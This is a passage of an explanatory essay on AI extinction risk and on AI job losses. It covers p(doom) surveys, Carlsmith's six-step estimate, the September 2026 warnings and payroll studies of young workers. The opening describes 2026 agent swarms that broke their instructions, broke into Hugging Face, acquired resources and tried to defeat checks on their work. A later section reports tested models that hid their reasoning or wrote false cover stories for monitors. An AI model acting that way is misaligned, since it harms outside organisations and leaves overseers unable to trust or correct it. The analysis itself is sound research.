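The 2026 cases also support part of the claim that what machines pursue together conflicts with human interests. The agents broke their instructions, damaged other people's security and tried to defeat the checks on their work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasises that the swarms acquired resources and internet access. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that machines would seek these as instrumental goals. But over-persistence is enough to explain the agents' behaviour, without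 assuming that they were hostile or indifferent to human life.

Supporters of the theory should also say what would count against it. Rao complains that some commentators treat every detail as confirmation, even the agents' mistake about the scorer, arguing that a well-designed test would have worked as the agents imagined. If a group abandoned its projects as soon as its members received new tasks, for example, that should count against the theory.

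The evidence on whether people can stop such agents is mixed. People shut down the July agents and locked them out of Hugging Face without a struggle. But they took a long time to understand what was happening, and the investigators later had to rely on one of the models involved to read the records. So far, people have had more trouble noticing a swarm than stopping one. That difficulty is a warning about more capable agents that try to stay hidden, but people did not permanently lose control in this case.

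The cases provide no evidence about extinction itself. The agents controlled no weapons, factories or power stations. Even the botnet in Amodei's forecast would be an economic disaster that fell far short of killing everyone.

### The forecasts by December 2026

Neither forecast was due by early December 2026. Cotra's six months end in late February 2027, and Amodei's period runs from mid-March to mid-September. Apart from Cotra's clarification in August, neither appears to have revised their forecast, and nobody had publicly reported a lasting hidden deployment or a botnet on the scale Amodei described. In mid-November, Jurkovic, who wants a pause or a sharp slowdown within a year, still discussed an incident ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack as something that might happen (*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, 2026).

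The rapid progress that both forecasts assume has continued. Jurkovic cites a METR report from November on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Ryan Greenblatt, one of Cotra's fellow investigators, the scenario *AI 2027* does not reach a similar speed-up until March 2027. Cotra's record suggests that she does not usually overestimate the pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews her January forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for one model was already about 12 hours. Although that estimate was very uncertain, she thought her forecast was much too cautious. She could still be wrong about what agents will try to do with their abilities, even if she is right about how capable they will be.

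Both forecasts are about what agents could do, so they might come true without any visible event. A hidden deployment would be especially hard to detect, so a February with no known cases would not prove Cotra wrong. A company could run a better test by having agents try to set up a hidden deployment in a sealed copy of its systems while its staff look for it. The outside evaluators whom Amodei and Altman have promised to admit would be well placed to check the result.

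## Expert estimates and surveys of extinction risk

Many researchers put a number on how likely extinction is, which they call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The number expresses a degree of belief, because no experiment can measure the risk and there are no past cases to count. Someone who says 10% is as confident that AI will cause a catastrophe as they would be of blindly drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

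Many people base their estimates on intuition. Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of doom at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%, Elon Musk says around 20%, and Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates may also refer to different outcomes, since some people use "doom" only for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

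Researchers can be more careful by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and estimating each one, by surveying many people, or by having people debate their estimates. All of these methods still depend on people's judgement about an event that has never happened.

### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They put differently worded questions about extinction to different, randomly chosen respondents:

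| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the median, or middle answer, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents still thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

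Respondents who read about losing control of AI gave a higher median (last row) than the median for AI causing the outcome in any way (first row), perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. The two medians cannot both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047. When they asked when every occupation could be fully automated, it was 2116. Because the wording shifted the median by 69 years, these answers are not precise measurements.

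*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result does not measure how likely they think extinction is, since respondents might want a halt for different reasons, such as a 2% chance of extinction or the threat of cyberattacks.

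### Superforecasters and AI experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament to test whether argument could bring people's estimates of the risks to humanity closer together. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers.

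The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Their median estimates for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were about 2% and 12%, respectively. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered rewards for predicting other participants' estimates and for writing persuasive explanations. After months of debate in mixed teams, the two groups' estimates were almost as far apart as before.

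The institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's best arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were closer on a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

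By 2025, the institute could check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been on short-range questions and how much they worried about extinction.

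### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the danger into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the whole chain must be complete by 2070:

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
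| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

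The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. This is an estimate of the probability that people permanently lose power, which they might survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. Anyone who now considers the first two steps certain but keeps his other figures gets about 10%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises his original estimate to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2%. The report's reviewers differed far more, with estimates ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

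Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky object to the method itself. Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look improbable. They may also forget that if the early steps happen, the later ones become more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three steps has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance of all three is 51.2% if AI is hard to control and 0.8% if it is easy, so the true overall chance is the average of the two, 26%.

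Carlsmith tried to avoid this mistake by having each probability assume that the earlier steps had happened, but he acknowledged that such a world is hard to imagine. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result. People who don't break the danger into steps can instead overestimate it, because a vivid story often seems more likely than any of its parts. The list of steps is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Somebody who agrees with Carlsmith on everything except whether people could stop the spread of damage can replace his 40% with 4%, which reduces the total to 0.5%.

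### The warnings of September 2026

These numbers mostly interested specialists until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 and that this was not a marketing stunt (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

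Coxon's argument was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much pressure, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

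Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger's estimate made the warning much stronger, because Coxon's word "could" is compatible with any probability above zero.

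Others supported the warning without making the same claim. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board that week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. The headline mentions extinction, but this statement is about control. Christiano also wrote that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die", which would still leave survivors.

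Within days, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes part of the shock to a difference in language. People inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 Americans, dated 9 September 2026, 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Blue Rose works with Democrats and that critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The polls also asked about different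 outcomes, since AI could threaten humanity's survival without destroying it, so the two figures don't show an 11-point rise in a year.

President Donald Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*). Vice President JD Vance said that Americans "should not be scared" and called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He told the companies not to build Frankenstein and then ask the government to regulate it. At the end of September, he said that many Americans imagine Skynet, the system in the *Terminator* films that seizes nuclear weapons and sends robots to kill people, but "that's just not gonna happen" (IANS, 2026, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*).

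Vance gave no argument against the slower takeovers that researchers describe, in which people hand over control themselves. He did acknowledge some dangers, naming hacking as the most obvious one from the most advanced models and saying that careless developers could hurt people.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, describes the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

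An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Mills's sources indicate that the worry extended beyond one disillusioned employee. But they are not a random sample of staff, and they expressed fear about releasing a model rather than estimating the risk of extinction.

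### Is the fear marketing?

The timing of the warnings made people suspicious. When Hubinger posted his estimate, Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes a fortnight in which both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and strict rules could be easier for rich companies to follow than for smaller rivals.

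The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler version of this charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he argues that the industry has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. For years, he writes, technology companies have promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The public already knew many stories about intelligent machines, and journalists had little practice in challenging technologists, so they assumed that the people who make AI must know best. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on television, the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that arguing over probabilities misses the point and that the right response is to question the whole framing.

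The usual reply is that many of the people giving the warning have nothing to gain financially from it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and many academics signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Turing, Wiener and Good expressed the same fear decades before any AI company existed.

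This reply answers the claim that the fear is a sales trick. It is a weaker answer to Ball, who thinks the technologists now believe their own myth, because sincere people can be wrong. The people who speak for AI safety are also not a neutral sample, since somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone is more likely to take a job preventing it. But Ball's explanation of why people believe the story does not show that it is false. Agents did break into Hugging Face, and a critic still has to say which step between such an incident and extinction would fail.

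In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think and defends him against false claims about his career. But Marcus rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and says that Coxon makes some claims that are speculative or outside his expertise. It is sensible to treat these questions separately, since someone can learn what colleagues believe by working with them without learning what will happen.

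Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other powerful AI systems to fight back. He is more afraid of people who use AI to kill. His first argument contradicts Bostrom's thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so Franzen would need to explain why intelligence would make an AI value people. His second argument depends on the other systems not colluding with the one they are supposed to fight.

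### Who has been right about the pace of AI?

If nobody can check a forecast of extinction, the best alternative is to check the same people's other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk.

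He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done well. Some of the misses were large:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
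| Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The median researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | By November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used AI to prove one, the Riemann hypothesis, as Mills reports |

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first calculated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Todd gives a range of 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It was still closer than the forecasts of most people who dismissed it.

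These results weaken the charge that the companies' claims about rapid progress were just marketing, since those claims were nearly right. They also give us reason to trust superforecasters less about the near future of AI. But the pace of AI progress is little evidence about the later steps towards extinction. Suppose a superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.38% because she gave extremely powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of killing everyone if it did. If she became certain that it would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 1.9%.

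In Todd's scoring, he and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right about how slowly it will change the world. An extinction forecast requires judgements about both, and about what goals machines would have. Faster progress may make extinction more likely by leaving less time to solve the problem of control, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from scores on mathematics tests.

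### How much weight the figures can bear

The best-known estimates look like answers to one question, but they are not:

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
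| Carlsmith, 2022 | Permanent loss of power | 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |

Amodei's figure is the highest in the table and covers the vaguest outcome, so he may be less worried about extinction than Hubinger is. The deadlines matter just as much. Hubinger's estimate is far more alarming than the same percentage with a deadline of 2100. A 10% risk in every decade from 2026 to 2100 would give a 54% chance of extinction, though Hubinger did not say that the risk would stay constant, and it might be concentrated in a few dangerous years.

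A more serious problem is that there are no past cases against which to check these estimates. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Suppose somebody gives equal credence to Hubinger's 10% and to a rival estimate of 0.1%. If everyone is alive ten years later, her credence in Hubinger's figure should fall only from 50% to 47%. If humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to confirm that he was right.

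The people who give estimates are not typical either. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part, and those who had thought about AI risk may have been more willing to answer. Even if none of the others shared their concern, 6% to 8% of everyone invited would still have given an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Many of the experts in the forecasting tournament had ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a priority. Superforecasters have less of a stake in the subject, but they built their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two and usually have precedents.

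Averaging such estimates does not remove errors that everyone shares, and a moderate average can hide disagreement about how the world works. The estimates are better evidence of what people believe than of what machines will do. They show that concern about extinction is common among people who know the technology well, and that argument has done little to reduce their disagreement with sceptics. This is enough to justify taking the danger seriously, but not to decide whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

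Almost none of these surveys covers groups of machines separately. Grace and colleagues asked about an inability to control "future advanced AI systems", and Carlsmith considered the combined effect of all power-seeking systems. Respondents could have given the same number whether they feared one superintelligence, thousands of cooperating agents or a gradual handover. Self-organising machines are only one way AI could kill everyone, so a person's estimate of that risk should be no higher than their estimate of the extinction risk from AI as a whole. It would be better to ask respondents for the overall figure first and then how much of it depends on machines coordinating without instructions.

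## Why job losses and loss of control are separate questions

People often discuss job losses and loss of control as if they were one subject, and take news about employment as evidence for or against extinction. But the two harms have different causes and mostly different remedies:

| | Job losses | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI does some work well and cheaply enough for employers to need fewer people | AI pursues something its owners do not want, and they cannot correct or stop it |
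| Does anyone choose it? | Yes, managers decide whom to hire and dismiss | Nobody has to, though companies choose to run the risk |
| Data | Payroll records, official surveys and layoff announcements | A few incidents, laboratory tests and expert opinion |
| Timing | Possibly under way for some young workers | Brief failures in 2026; nobody knows when or whether a lasting one will come |
| Can people reverse it? | Often, but slowly and at a cost to the workers | Yes for brief failures, perhaps never for a severe one |
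| Remedies | Unemployment pay, retraining, support for hiring beginners | Monitoring, secure test environments, limits on what agents can reach |

Employers choose to replace clerks with software, and the clerks bear much of the harm. Companies don't want to lose control of their agents, so they have a self-interested reason to prevent it that they lack with job losses. Competition may still push them to take the risk, and the damage may fall on somebody else, as it did on Hugging Face.

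A company can reverse job losses by hiring people again if a chatbot turns out badly, but the people it dismissed may not recover what they lost. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most. A loss of control becomes irreversible if the systems can prevent people from correcting it, and people might not discover this until they tried.

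Job losses and loss of control have few remedies in common. Unemployment pay does nothing to contain an AI agent, and monitoring an agent closely doesn't make it less able to replace a clerk. Slower development is an exception, because it would give both workers and safety researchers more time. According to *When AI goes rogue*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers at AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

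### Neither harm implies the other

In Denmark, people kept both their jobs and control of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI with monthly government records up to December 2024. Marketing staff used chatbots to draft advertisements, and teachers used them to spot homework written by AI. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out one larger than 2%. Employers had reorganised tasks instead. The chatbots of that period mostly waited for each instruction, so there was also little risk of losing control of them.

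AI can replace workers while people still control it. In May 2026, American employers attributed 38,579 announced job cuts to AI. If that was the true reason, AI was doing, or would soon do, what they had bought it to do.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that people can lose control, at least for a time, without losing jobs. OpenAI did not know for days what its agents were doing, and there is no report that the attack put anyone out of work. The Star reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. People regained control in these cases, so none of them is an example of the lasting loss that researchers fear most.

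The only examples of people losing both their jobs and control of AI are fictional, such as the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. In that story, AI and robots take over nearly all the work, and people later find that they cannot overrule them. Some researchers think that replacing workers could itself cause the loss of control, but that does not follow from job losses alone.

### Two bad inferences

Job losses and loss of control can each happen without the other, but greater capability makes both more likely. An agent that can work for days without help is a better substitute for an employee, and it also has more time to do something its owner does not want.

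AI can be dangerous even when the labour market is calm. Employment depends on which products companies can buy, how quickly they reorganise and how much their customers want. These factors don't limit an agent that breaks into a computer. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model, which no employer except its developer could have used to replace workers.

Layoffs may show that AI can do certain work, but they do not show whether it has goals of its own or could evade its supervisors. It is therefore a mistake to treat them as a sign that machines are turning against people. If anything, employers would rather give work to a system that reliably follows instructions.

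Job losses are some evidence about the risk of losing control, because extremely capable AI could cause both. Suppose there is an even chance that such AI arrives by some date. If it does, there is a 60% chance of mass unemployment and a 10% chance that people permanently lose control. If it doesn't, the chances are 10% and zero. With these invented figures, the overall risk of losing control is 5%. Somebody who learns only that mass unemployment has happened should raise that estimate to about 9%, and somebody who learns only that it hasn't should lower it to about 3%. Employment is evidence here only because it is an indirect sign of how capable AI is. Researchers can test capability directly, and once they have done so, they would learn nothing more about control from the labour market in this example.

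### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers in total. Three Stanford economists published a study of its records in August 2025 and updated it a year later. The updated study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups using an existing score of how far a language model could speed up the tasks in each.

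Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing those they already had. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

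By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the study became known for its 13% figure, but that came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so it is wrong to say the gap has grown from 13% to 19%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first finding is that they see no widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They also do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys, and the sample has too many big firms and exposed occupations to be typical.

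But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Leaving out technology firms or adjusting for remote work doesn't remove it either. These checks rule out some simple explanations, but not every other difference between, say, software developers and care workers.

### What else could explain the gap

Beginners in office jobs have lost ground before, without any help from language models. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to compare the recent decline with what happened around two earlier recessions. They measured how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. Converted from logarithms into percentages, the results are:

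| Period and data | Relative fall for young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Recent, government employment records from 21 states | 16% |
| Recent, national household survey | 12% |
| The 2001 recession and its aftermath, state records | 15% |
| The 2008–09 recession and its aftermath, state records | 18% |

The recent fall is about as large as the earlier ones, which had nothing to do with generative AI. Older workers in exposed jobs also lost ground in the earlier periods, but this time their employment appears to have held steady or grown slightly. The household figure also depends on the method of averaging, and another method reduces it to about 2%. Meng and Chen conclude that exposed jobs have probably become harder for the youngest workers to get, but that these data cannot show whether AI is responsible.

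Other researchers have found conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that employment fell more in exposed occupations only among younger workers, with at most a slight effect on total unemployment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. The Brookings article also cites evidence that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused the start of that decline.

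Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale of how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI had been automating work on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable jobs should have shrunk, but the mix was broadly stable. This is good evidence against an upheaval in the job market by mid-2025, but weaker evidence against a problem limited to beginners, because they make up a small part of the workforce.

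The evidence from outside the United States is no clearer. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI declined after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In Germany, economists who accounted for remote work and the recession found no statistically significant link between exposure to AI and young people's employment. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a slowing economy and a long-running skills mismatch.

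In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly assigned whether the work was standardised or complex, requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

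The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people over the next two years, and their hiring of beginners even more. They were reporting intentions, not actual hiring, but their answers suggest that beginners would be affected first because employers tend to give them the standardised work. If AI does that work instead, firms may later run short of experienced people, because those jobs used to train them.

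### The figures of December 2026

Layoff announcements are easier to track than gaps between occupations, but they are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 4 December), Lichtenberg (2026) reports the latest count by Goldman Sachs economists. From May 2023 to October 2026, American companies announced 208,000 layoffs for which they named AI as a reason. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month.

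The count leaves out hiring freezes and posts that stay empty after someone leaves, which seem to account for most of the effect on young workers. Goldman's own model is meant to include such effects, and in June Goldman used it to estimate that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. But the count can also be too high, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, says a company may also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does not do the work of the people who leave.

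The monthly figures have also been erratic. Challenger's firm counted 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October, when employers more often cited market and economic conditions. AI's ability to replace people is unlikely to have fallen that sharply in five months, so the figures must partly reflect what companies choose to say.

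AI has created work too. Goldman estimates that employment in construction connected with data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the industry's normal trend. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting this figure from the job losses, because construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and because the losses are a count of announcements while Goldman's figure is a statistical estimate. A customer-service worker in Ohio also can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana.

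According to the Census Bureau's survey, 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, and 28.2% expect to within six months. In computing and publishing, more than 60% use it. Goldman finds that industries with higher adoption have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. But a correlation between industries doesn't show which caused which.

Some job losses from AI may be yet to come. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects companies to neither hire nor fire much for another year. The bank also forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that companies have in the past saved layoffs due to automation for a downturn. Total American employment fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected growth of 90,000, but one weak month doesn't prove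 that a downturn has begun. If one comes, it will be hard to distinguish the layoffs caused by the recession from those AI had already made possible.

### Amodei and LeCun on office jobs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects far more than these figures show. He said in a May 2025 interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Thompson calls this forecast audacious in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. Amodei still held this view a year later, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thought it might take only 18 months.

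Yann LeCun, who also dismisses fears of extinction, told people not to listen to chief executives about job losses. In *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026), he says they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He would rather people listened to economists, many of whom doubt that AI will eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs. He sees AI as another set of tools that makes people more efficient, with nothing "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions. He also worries about how the warnings affect high school students, some of whom have become depressed after reading that AI will take their jobs and then cause human extinction. He advises them to go to college anyway.

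The payroll data allow a rough check of Amodei's forecast. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 11% in 43 months. At that pace it would fall by about 15% in five years, and it would have to fall more than four times as fast to halve in that time. Amodei may still be right, since his deadline is not until 2030 and a recession or a jump in what agents can do could speed up the decline, but there is no sign of a loss of half in the employment figures so far.

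LeCun's position fits those figures better, though his reasons are less convincing. Amodei's financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The comparison with earlier revolutions depends on people still having abilities that machines lack. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that in earlier waves of innovation, people stayed employed and their wages rose because human abilities were general. Economists who studied those waves had no example of a machine with a similar range of abilities.

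Amodei takes both job losses and loss of control seriously, and LeCun plays both down, which may be why their followers accept or dismiss the two harms together. A person could reasonably agree with LeCun about jobs and with Amodei about control, or the reverse.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Job losses also feature in a dispute about which AI risks deserve attention. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*.

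Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a crude standard, and thinks the risk AI poses to the whole species should be no higher than that. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is still equivalent to 800 deaths on average. He also considers the dispute unnecessary, since good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk.

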